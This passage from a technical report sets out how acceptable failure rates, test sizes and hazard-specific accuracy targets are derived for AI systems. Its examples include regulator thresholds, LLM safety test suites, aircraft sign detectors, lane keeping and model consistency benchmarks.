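If 10,000 children attend the schools on the routes, the average risk to each is 8 in a million a year, which is in the middle region. A better camera that halved the risk would prevent 0.04 deaths a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, the camera is worth £66,000 a year.

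An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a camera that costs £100,000 a year, but ALARP might still require it. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit, with the multiple rising as the risk approaches the intolerable region. The children's risk is near the bottom of the range. The operator would have to buy the camera at £60,000 and could probably refuse at £600,000, while £100,000 is open to argument. Rerouting the vans at half past three would cost far less than any of these prices, so the operator should do that first.

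An average risk per person can hide the number of deaths and the higher risk to some people. If the same collisions were spread over 100,000 children, each child's risk would drop below 1 in a million, but just as many children would die. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) partly addresses this by assessing the risk to "hypothetical persons", such as the person most exposed. For the vans, that might be a child who crosses in front of them every school day. HSE also considers public concern about a risk, which can matter more than the average. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the framework that divides risks into these regions.

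### Comparison with people or an earlier system

Many uses have neither an agreed scale nor established good practice. For these, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends comparative thresholds in its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which covers applications built on large language models (LLMs). If an application takes over work from people, it should do at least as well as they did. It should also be at least as safe as its previous version and the model it is built on, and at least average among similar applications.

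Comparison with people is the most appealing of these because it shows whether anybody would be better off, but the result depends heavily on which people are chosen. Suppose the ward's nurses recognise 90% of sepsis cases in time by day and 70% at night. A new arrangement that recognises 80% at all hours would be worse by day and better at night, and might look like no change against the nurses' round-the-clock average. It would look poor against a sepsis specialist, although no specialist is on the ward at four in the morning.

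The sensible comparison is with what would happen in the same place, at the same hour, without the system. To make it, the hospital has to measure its own performance before installing anything. It also needs a minimum standard, because if a ward already misses half its cases, a system that only matches it is not good enough.

A second objection to the comparison is that total errors can fall while one kind of error increases. Suppose that in 1,000 close encounters, unaided drivers hit 20 people, five of them children, while drivers with a new braking system hit 15, of whom 12 are children. The system prevents five collisions overall but more than doubles the number of children hit. The right response is to compare each risk separately and require the new system to be no worse for children. However, children appear in only a fraction of encounters, so the operator needs much more driving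 to get a reliable figure for them.

How much failure is acceptable also depends on who bears the errors. When a driver reads messages because the van "brakes by itself", the driver gains some convenience and a cyclist takes on the extra risk. Supporters of a system that reduces total harm can reply that rejecting it burdens the people it would have saved, who never agreed to that either. This is a strong reply, but it does not justify every distribution of harm. A stricter rule would require an overall improvement and also keep the most exposed person's risk under a fixed limit, as in HSE's method.

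If a team compares each new version only with the previous one and accepts any drop of up to one percentage point, the score can fall from 95% to 85% over ten releases without any release failing the comparison. Keeping the first approved version as a permanent reference prevents this.

A model can rank well and still fail too often for a particular use. *Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), tests how often models refuse or safely redirect harmful requests. A score of 88% puts a model in the top third, and 84% or less puts it in the bottom third. A model in the top third may still go along with almost one harmful request in eight. The test uses 50 prompts in four scenarios. Even if that yields 200 independent answers, chance alone can move a score by about five points either way, more than the four-point gap between the top and bottom thirds.

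### Zero tolerance for named failures

IMDA treats failures as "hard gates" when they involve severe or irreversible harm, or when regulation sets the pass mark. No test failures are allowed for illegal content, such as terrorist material, or for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. The developer fixes any failures and retests until there are none.

Zero failures on a list of known prompts does not mean zero failures in use, and IMDA says an application may still produce such content in unusual cases. Repeated fixing also weakens the evidence, because a developer who has patched the same 200 prompts five times knows that those prompts now work but may know little about others. Keeping some prompts from the people doing the fixing would help.

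The FAA allows no single failure in an aircraft to be catastrophic. It tells designers to assume that any part will fail, however unlikely that is, so engineers can check the rule without statistics. A benefits office could have a similar rule that no single wrong output from a chatbot can stop somebody's payments. A reviewer could check this by examining what the chatbot is connected to and who must approve its actions.

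The only way to eliminate a risk entirely is to avoid the activity, since HSE accepts that some risk remains in any activity that continues. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because no control seemed dependable enough. It also bars people under 18 from certain work with lead, which HSE attributes to public concern. A hospital could similarly decide that a chatbot will never recommend a drug dose, and leave that function out.

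### Setting the mark before the test

IMDA wants every organisation to set its thresholds before testing, as the AI Act requires of providers. The organisation may adjust a threshold afterwards, but only with evidence and a written record. It might tighten the threshold if the failures turn out worse than expected, or relax it if a later safeguard catches them. If a use is too new to have a reference point, IMDA also allows a threshold based on a quick trial with part of the test set. This is in tension with setting thresholds before testing, because a threshold derived from the system's own results reflects how the system performs and may be unrelated to the harm. At the least, the prompts from the trial should not count towards the final score.

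IMDA's main example is Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for government agencies. GovTech's *Litmus* page describes it as a proof of concept. Litmus offers 1,600 prompts on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. According to GovTech's *How It Works*, the security tests include role-play designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and the advice tests check for unqualified medical advice. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, but an agency can change this threshold. The reasoning is that most users mean no harm, a few will try to get unsafe responses, and no application can resist every clever attack.

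If an agency ran all 1,600 prompts, an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass with a score of 95%. If the prompts were split evenly across the four categories, all 80 could be in specialised advice, and one in five answers in that category would be unsafe. IMDA therefore adds a rule that a single failure must be investigated and remedied, whatever the overall score, if it involves harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens.

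The 5% failure rate also applies to prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. If a chatbot answers a million questions a year and one in 1,000 is similarly provocative, a 5% failure rate on those questions means about 50 unsafe answers a year. An agency needs such an estimate to judge whether a 95% requirement is strict or lax.

An application whose true failure rate on such prompts is 5.5% would still pass a 1,600-prompt test by chance about one time in five. An agency that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% should allow about 65 unsafe answers instead of 80.

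IMDA lets each organisation choose its own threshold, much as the AI Act leaves the choice to the provider. AI companies have mostly governed themselves. By contrast, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies have to prove that they meet it. Governments do not always set the same limit. The accepted yearly chance of reactor failure is 1 in 10,000 in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France, but in neither country did the reactor's operator choose the figure.

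### How many tests a limit needs

The number of tests a limit needs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it meets, and testers draw n of those inputs independently. The probability that the system passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean run would be surprising for a system with failure rate p, and more surprising still for a worse one. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

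n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The top line is about −3, and for small p the bottom line is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

One failure raises the number of test prompts required from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. Passing all 1,600 Litmus prompts shows only that an application's failure rate is below about 0.19%. If users sent 100,000 comparable prompts in a year, a rate just under that limit could still produce close to 190 unsafe answers. A perfect score on a test of this size is therefore fairly weak evidence that an application meets a hard gate.

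The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,600 prompts were 160 questions, each worded in ten ways, and the application always got all ten versions right or all ten wrong. They would then count as only 160 independent prompts, and a test with no failures would support a limit of only about 1.9%. Asking the same question ten times has a similar drawback. IMDA recommends repetition because an LLM's answers vary between runs, but repeated runs give no information about how the application handles other questions.

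A failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs. A fixed model of the kind used to detect signs always gives the same answer to the same input, so Pai defines its failure rate as the total probability of encountering the inputs it gets wrong. If a van's detector misses 10% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% in dry weather, it misses about 0.6% of them in a town where 5% of encounters happen in rain. In a town where 40% happen in rain, it misses about 4%, so a test without failures in the first town would be very little evidence of how the detector performs in the second.

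### Limits that no test can reach

Three billion flight hours is about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate that many. One could reasonably object that a limit nobody can test is only for show, and that it may encourage engineers to adjust their assumptions until the calculated result meets the limit.

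For hardware, engineers can test redundant units separately instead of testing the whole limit at once. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights, and showing the rate for each unit takes about 300,000 hours of testing. This calculation depends on the units failing independently. If one failure in 100 also disables the other unit, the combined probability rises to 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophe. The FAA therefore treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also does not accept a calculation that meets the one-in-a-billion limit if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Two copies of one pedestrian detector, like two copies of the sepsis program, would not count as independent.

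Aviation has never given ordinary software a failure probability. Pai explains that the guidelines instead call for more rigorous development as the possible consequences get worse, so that developers find and correct their mistakes. This answers the objection for software because it does not rely on a probability, but it is less convincing for a learned model, which can follow a faultless development process and still be wrong about an image unlike those in its training data. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both rigorous development and a numerical target for learned components.

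Regulators also use other requirements in place of a numerical limit when they cannot estimate the probability of failure. Evacuations differ so much that the FAA cannot determine a probability for failures of some emergency exit equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. When a likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen. A hospital that wants a chatbot to suggest drug doses may be unable to run the 300,000 tests without a failure needed to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. It could instead assume that the chatbot will suggest a wrong dose, and have a pharmacist check every dose before it reaches a patient.

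## From a hazard to an accuracy target

If regulators demand numerical targets for learned components, as Pai expects, someone has to decide how to set them. A limit on harm is a rate of failures per flight or per hour, but developers usually test a detector by measuring its recall on a set of images. Converting the failure rate into a target for the detector requires several assumptions. The system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs is a useful example because Pai writes out most of these assumptions.

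### Twelve images of one sign

The system consists of a camera at the front of the aircraft, a neural network that looks for no-entry signs in each image, and a simple rule for when to warn the crew. The design comes from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai leaves out the automatic braking and considers only the warning.

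A fault tree divides the allowance for a minor failure, 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, among the parts of the system and allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to missing a sign. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai follows the earlier study in halving the figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The calculation then treats each taxi operation as one approach to one sign. Pai corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missed sign as a loss of the warning system, because a sign can go unreported while all the equipment is working normally.

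The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. The network must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 more while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign, enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

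The system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign when seven or more images are misses. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign is a binomial sum:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. (Two of the printed formulas have n − 1 in the last exponent where they need n − i, but the results match the correct version.)

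At p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 4.7 in 100,000, and the remaining terms bring the total to about 5 in 100,000. This is a quarter of the limit of 20 in 100,000, which the total reaches when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9 on test images that contain a sign.

The test must then be large enough to tell a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.124. Pai takes half the gap, 0.012, as the tolerance ε, and accepts a chance δ of 1 in 1,000 that the measured rate is off by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed as long as the test images are independent, gives the size of the test:

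n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images

This is pessimistic. With the normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, about 6,800 images would do.

### What independence is worth

The system misses only one sign in 20,000, even though the network may miss one image in ten. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the misses being independent, meaning that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The table compares five imaginary detectors, three of which have exactly the recall that Pai requires.

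| Pattern of misses | Recall per image | Signs missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one image in ten | 0.900 | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter of it |
| One approach in 100 fails completely, other misses independent | 0.900 | 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| One approach in ten fails completely, no other misses | 0.900 | 1 in 10 | 500 times |
| One approach in 1,000 fails completely, no other misses | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 times |
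| The first four images of every approach, no other misses | 0.667 | None | Well within it |

The fourth detector has recall well above the target but still breaks the limit. The fifth has recall well below the target, because it cannot read signs at the far end of its range, but it meets the limit because it never misses a sign altogether. A recall of 0.9 per image is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the limit.

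A more realistic detector might behave as the formula assumes on most approaches and fail completely on a small share of them, q. The chance of missing a sign is then:

q + (1 − q) × 0.00005

This stays below 0.0002 only if q is less than about 0.00015, or one approach in 6,700. Complete failures at that rate would lower recall per image from 0.9 to 0.89987. A test with a tolerance of 0.012 could not detect this drop, which is about ninety times smaller.

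The result depends even more on the assumption when the limit is strict. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector that may need one of the two most demanding levels of development rigour when its output helps an aircraft steer itself. Suppose the limit became 10,000 times stricter, which is the difference between a minor and a hazardous failure on the aviation scale. The binomial formula would then accept a miss rate of about 3.1% instead of 12.4%. Cutting the misses to a quarter is unlikely to make the loss of a whole sign 10,000 times rarer on a real taxiway, because some approaches will have snow on the sign or low sun in the camera, and the formula doesn't account for either.

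### Single misses and long runs

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so it is doubtful that misses are independent from one image to the next, although some are isolated. *CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the network gets an image wrong but would get it right if a single pixel changed, and an error in one frame need not make an error in the next more likely. In the second, the network is working in conditions that are hard or were rare in its training data, and errors follow one another. EASA warns that a good average over all conditions can hide poor performance in these, and recommends checking the averages over subsets.

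Both kinds occur in practice. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) found brief misses in a few percent of about 8,000 video frames. For example, a detector might miss a cyclist in one frame but detect the same cyclist in the frames before and after it. Detectors of this type compare objects with a grid of reference boxes, and the score can drop sharply when a moving object passes from one box to the next. Voting over 12 images deals well with these misses.

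It does little against misses with a lasting cause. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that a laser-based detector loses for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb the laser light, and then finds again. Motro and Ghosh calculate that if 5% of detections fail independently, three misses in a row are so unlikely that the probability of the car still being there drops from 99.9% to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it drops only to 87.5%. Building persistence into a tracker improved its performance with all three detectors they tried.

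Runs of misses can also be much longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) shows a real car, directly in the path of the recording vehicle, that a detector missed for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames in a row at ten frames a second. Even a detector that missed half of all frames independently would produce such a run with a probability of about 1 in 10^48. The case was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often such runs happen, but one is enough to rule out independence for that detector.

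### Pai's reply

Pai concedes that the camera images are correlated and so do not meet the conditions for a binomial model, but argues that the model serves only to specify the requirements. Anyone verifying them must use realistic, correlated data, not the binomial formula. The original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations is also a requirement, so a detector whose misses came in runs would fail verification even if its recall were good enough.

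This answer is sound for verification. A team that checks the limit on whole approaches will find clustered misses, whatever formula was used to choose the recall target. But Pai also says that the requirements meet the limit "by construction", which is true of the recall requirement only if the misses are independent.

Among detectors with the same recall, one with random misses is close to the best, so requirements based on random failure do not describe the tolerable worst case. With a recall of 0.9, the worst possible pattern has exactly seven misses in each failed approach and would lose about one sign in six. A further argument for treating random failure as the tolerable worst case is that it lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, but this compares detectors with different recall.

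Testing whole approaches is practical here. By the usual rule of three divided by the limit, the test needs about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. At 12 images per approach, a test of 26,393 images would cover only about 2,200 approaches, but that test requires independent images, and images of the same approach are not independent. Strictly meeting this condition would take one image from each of 26,393 approaches. If the team kept the other 11 images from each approach, it could test the limit directly and allow one missed sign. The approaches would also have to cover different airports, seasons and times of day, since repeated approaches to one sign at noon are not independent either.

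An easier check can expose the problem early. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, about 28% of approaches have no misses, 38% have one, 23% have two and 11% have three or more. Suppose a team records 50 approaches and finds that 45 have no misses and five have ten or more. The overall miss rate might still be close to 10%, but the team would have to reject the binomial model and would know to look at what the five approaches have in common.

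### Adding unusual cases to the calculation

The derivation itself can also allow for persistent misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) partly does this. In its stopped-car case, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* later reused, it takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash. A car braking gently from 40 km/h needs 55 frames to stop, so the paper calculates the probability that the detector misses at least 14 of the 55.

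They split the scenes into crowded and uncrowded ones and raised each measured miss rate to allow for the size of the sample.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with allowance for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

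The overall chance, weighted by how common each type of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 for each encounter with a stopped car. Although the detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, they contribute almost nine-tenths of this chance because their estimate rests on only 67 frames. A developer should collect more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector, because the extra data alone could reduce the estimate considerably.

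The calculation still assumes that misses are independent within each kind of scene. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but recommend a separate formula for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably go on missing it. The simplest such formula would add the share of stopped cars that the detector never recognises. A share of only 1 in 10,000 would double the estimate. The roughly 1,500 test frames came from daytime summer driving around a small German city and could easily include no such car.

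### Lane keeping: from an hourly limit to three scores

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York tried a longer derivation in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025). They consider a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres a second. The car must stay within its safe area, with a probability of failure below 10^-8 per hour.

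They allot 4.7 × 10^-9 of this to one perception requirement: the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. When the camera loses the lane markings, the tracker may extend earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames. This implies a rate of 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds.

Shahbeigi and colleagues start with a per-frame error rate, p, and let it grow by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, rather than assuming that errors are independent over those 143 frames. The probability of errors throughout the 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10^-10, from which they derive an upper bound of 0.027 for p, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then adopt a minimum accuracy of 0.889, which they describe as a practical lower bound that accounts for other safeguards and validation results.

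The paper does not print the formula behind the 0.027, but the following reconstruction reproduces it:

p × (p × 1.05) × (p × 1.05²) × … × (p × 1.05^142) = 6 × 10^-10

Each factor seems to be the probability that the error continues in the next frame. But with p = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about frame 74 and the last is about 28, so the second half of the product is meaningless. It also greatly inflates the result, which makes the bound on p much too strict for the growth model it came from. Capping the factors at 1, so that an error that lasts long enough is certain to continue, raises the bound to about 0.24.

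| Assumption about the 143 frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.86 |
| Growth of 5% per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 |
| Growth of 5% per frame, uncapped (matches the printed bound) | 0.027 |
| All frames in a run fail together | 0.0000000006 |

The adopted accuracy of 0.889 allows an error rate of 0.111, four times the printed bound. This error rate is below the capped bound of 0.24, so the adopted accuracy may be defensible, but the capped bound depends on the growth factor, for which the paper gives no measurements. If the growth factor were 1.2 instead of 1.05, the capped bound would be about 0.07, and the adopted accuracy would no longer satisfy it.

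The bottom row of the table is a problem for every version. If a faded marking or an unfamiliar road surface makes the detector fail for as long as it is in view, only an extremely small error rate would be acceptable. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that probabilities cannot deal with such systematic failures, that developers must eliminate them, and that any reproducible failure found during validation means repeating the safety process. This is the right policy, but the accuracy target then covers only the errors that remain after someone has found and fixed the most dangerous ones.

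The paper also does not show how it converts a limit per hour into a limit per 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10^-10, the total would be about 1.5 in a million per hour, roughly 300 times the allowance. Correcting for this would lower the capped bound only from 0.24 to about 0.20, so it matters less than the choice of growth factor. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, which may explain the step.

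Recall and precision come from combining the 0.027 limit on errors with a limit on empty outputs. The detector may report no lane marking in at most 79.8% of frames, so that it will not go 94 frames without reporting one. This second limit assumes that empty outputs are independent between frames, which makes the probability of 94 in a row 0.798^94, or about 6 × 10^-10. The derivation therefore treats wrong outputs as persistent and empty outputs as independent, although a worn marking could cause a run of either.

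The resulting targets are a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Together they already guarantee a certain accuracy. For a given recall and precision, accuracy is lowest when every frame contains a marking, and is then:

1 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision − 1) = 1 ÷ (1/0.910 + 1/0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.906

Any detector that meets the recall and precision targets has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the separate accuracy target of 0.889 is redundant. On a highway where nearly every frame shows a marking, the recall and precision targets would also permit an error rate of up to about 0.094, more than three times the 0.027 used to derive them.

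A last requirement is that the mean squared error in the position of detected markings must be below 0.66 metres. The unit should be square metres, but the averaging is a more serious problem. A detector that places the marking perfectly in nine frames out of ten and is 2.5 metres off in the tenth has a mean squared error of 0.625 and passes. A detector that is perfect for 15 minutes and then 2.5 metres off for a minute and a half also passes, even though this sustained error is precisely the hazard.

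Derivations like these show that a detector with the stated scores meets the limit on harm if its errors last no longer than the model assumes and the test images resemble those it will process in use. Shahbeigi and colleagues trace each requirement to the one above it, so a reviewer can see which steps need evidence, whereas an unsupported claim that 0.889 was good enough would leave nothing to check. In both the aviation and the driving example, the most valuable evidence would be a measurement of how long errors last, and neither derivation includes one.

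### A separate target for false alarms

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present. A detector that reported a no-entry sign in every image would have perfect recall and satisfy all the requirements, but its warnings would be worthless. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic, and plans to include them.

Requiring more detections to confirm a sign makes false confirmations less likely but missed signs more likely. The table shows the effect of requiring five, six or seven detections out of 12. The last column is for a hypothetical network that falsely detects a sign in 10% of images without one, again independently.

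| Detections needed | Highest miss rate that meets the limit | Chance of a false warning in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 43 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 12% | 5 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 8% | 0.5 in 10,000 |

Requiring seven detections instead of five makes false warnings almost ninety times rarer, but the network must then miss at most half as many images to stay within the limit on missed signs. All three rules can meet this limit, so it does not determine which is best.

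False warnings also have many more opportunities to occur. An aircraft may pass one or two no-entry signs while taxiing, but a ten-minute taxi contains about 500 stretches of 1.2 seconds, nearly all without a sign. With the six-detection rule and a false detection rate of 10%, roughly one taxi operation in four would produce a false warning. Keeping false warnings to 2 in 10,000 operations would require a false detection rate below about 3% per image.

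Even that assumes errors are independent from one image to the next, but false detections persist just as misses do. EASA shows an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape. A cone does not change shape between images, so the detector would probably repeat the error often enough to satisfy a rule that requires six detections.

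Misses and false alarms need different units. A miss can happen only when there is something to detect, so it is natural to measure misses per encounter. A false alarm can happen whenever the system is on, so a rate per hour or per journey is more informative. Suppose each of the forty delivery vans drives 1,500 hours a year and makes one needless emergency stop every 1,000 hours. The fleet would make about 60 such stops a year, compared with eight close encounters with a child.

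*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a structured argument for the safety of an experimental pedestrian emergency brake, treats missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", or braking when no pedestrian is there, as separate hazards. It rates the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, although the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal. With a single accuracy score, a developer could offset an increase in one hazard with a reduction in the other.

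Two separate error counts would still treat a minor error like a dangerous one. Kaul and colleagues instead estimate what each error would require of the vehicle. For an object moving at a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is:

closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

A van with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, approaching a stationary car at 50 km/h, would have to brake at 2.7 m/s² if it detected the car 40 metres away, and at 6.1 m/s² if it detected the car only at 20 metres. The measure for a missed object is the highest braking demand during the miss, because the worst moment determines whether the vehicle can still avoid a crash. For a phantom object, the measure is the average demand multiplied by the duration of the phantom, which gives the speed the vehicle would lose for no reason.

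The car that went undetected for 16 seconds required braking of at most 2.4 metres per second squared, since both vehicles were slowing to a stop. A phantom that lasted 19 seconds never required hard braking in any single frame, but the lost speed added up to 26 km/h. Across two collections of recorded traffic, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the levels that Kaul and colleagues had chosen as critical. Because those levels are a matter of judgement and the vehicle in a recording cannot react to the detector's mistakes, they recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve attention, not to replace tests in which the vehicle does react.

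Salay and colleagues similarly count only the errors that can contribute to a particular hazard, such as failing to detect the car directly ahead. This approach would lead to different scores for the hazards discussed so far.

| Hazard | Common score | Score that fits the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The crew gets no warning of a no-entry sign | Recall per image | Approaches with fewer than six detections, per 10,000 |
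| The crew gets a warning where there is no sign | Precision per image | False warnings per 1,000 taxi operations |
| The car steers by a wrong lane position | Mean squared error | Runs of more than 143 frames with an error above 0.66 metres, per hour |
| The van does not brake for a child | Recall for all pedestrians | Close encounters in which the van brakes too late, per 1,000 |
| The van brakes for nothing | Overall accuracy | Needless emergency stops per 1,000 hours |

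The scores on the right are harder to measure. A developer can calculate recall from unrelated photographs, but needs continuous recordings of whole approaches, encounters and journeys to see how errors follow one another.

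## Stating the conditions in which a target must hold

Even a score for whole encounters averages over the weather. Suppose the vans' detector has a recall of 0.97 in clear weather and 0.50 in fog thin enough to lie within the operating domain, and that 5% of its operation is in fog. Its average recall is:

(0.95 × 0.97) + (0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.95

The detector would meet a target of 0.94 average recall while missing half the pedestrians in fog, and these would make up nearly half of all its misses. A detector that missed every pedestrian in fog would still average 0.92. The supplier could also raise the average to almost 0.97 by improving clear-weather recall to 0.99, without detecting any more pedestrians in fog.

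The 5% may also understate the danger, because fog often forms on winter mornings, when children walk to school. Recall averages only 0.90 across all close encounters with children if 15% of them happen in fog.

A separate target for fog solves this, but only if testers collect enough encounters in fog. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include about 50 in fog, and with so few, the measured recall could vary by chance from about 0.36 to 0.64.

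### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness covers both changed conditions and deliberate attacks. It overlaps with generalisation (handling new inputs of a familiar kind) and consistency (giving the same output for the same input). A system can pass a test of any one of these and still be dangerous.

| Property | A typical test | A hazard that this test alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new inputs | Run the detector on unseen pictures from the same summer's driving | The van does not brake for a child in fog |
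| Robustness to changed conditions | Reword each question to a benefits chatbot and ask each version once | The chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline on one try in ten |
| Consistency on repeated inputs | Show the detector the same picture many times | The detector overlooks a person in a wheelchair every time |
| Resistance to attack | Pay people to fool the detector with printed patterns | Ordinary mud on the lens hides a cyclist |

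*EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on 226 questions about land change, drawn from satellite imagery, and asked each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent, giving both right and wrong answers to only 11 questions, but it got 31 wrong all three times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had mixed results on 28 questions and got 15 wrong every time. Someone who took the majority of three answers would do slightly better with Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though it was less consistent, because it was right at least twice on 195 questions, compared with 190 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

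### Easy questions, repeated and varied

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency and robustness to small changes together. The Google researchers wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 prompts into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. A variant might rename the people, reorder the clauses or change the layout of a picture. Its correct answer may differ from the original's, but it requires the same skill.

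Eighteen models each answered every prompt six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

| Model | One try | Four repeats of one prompt | Four repeats of all four prompts |
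|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Repeats lower these models' scores a little, and variants lower them much more. If every answer from Gemini 4 Carbon had the same independent chance of being right, it would get all 16 right 49% of the time (0.956^16). The measured rate is 80.5% because its errors recur on particular prompts. But the variants within a family fail almost independently, since 0.938^4 is 77%, close to the measured figure. A tester with 16 runs therefore learns more from 16 variants than from 16 repeats. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors, so a tester who had tried only those three would have had little sign of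 the problem.

On average across the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts with mixed results. Repeating a prompt and taking a majority vote can help when results are mixed, but not when the model fails every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these scores are not failure rates for everyday use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeats, so that figure is not comparable with the 86%. The researchers also count a refusal as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. A benefits office might accept a refusal that sends the claimant to a member of staff, and would want to count refusals separately from wrong deadlines.

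The conditions should also include the model's settings. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. An office that tests a chatbot at high effort and then switches to a cheaper setting can no longer rely on the test.

### Three ways to write the requirement

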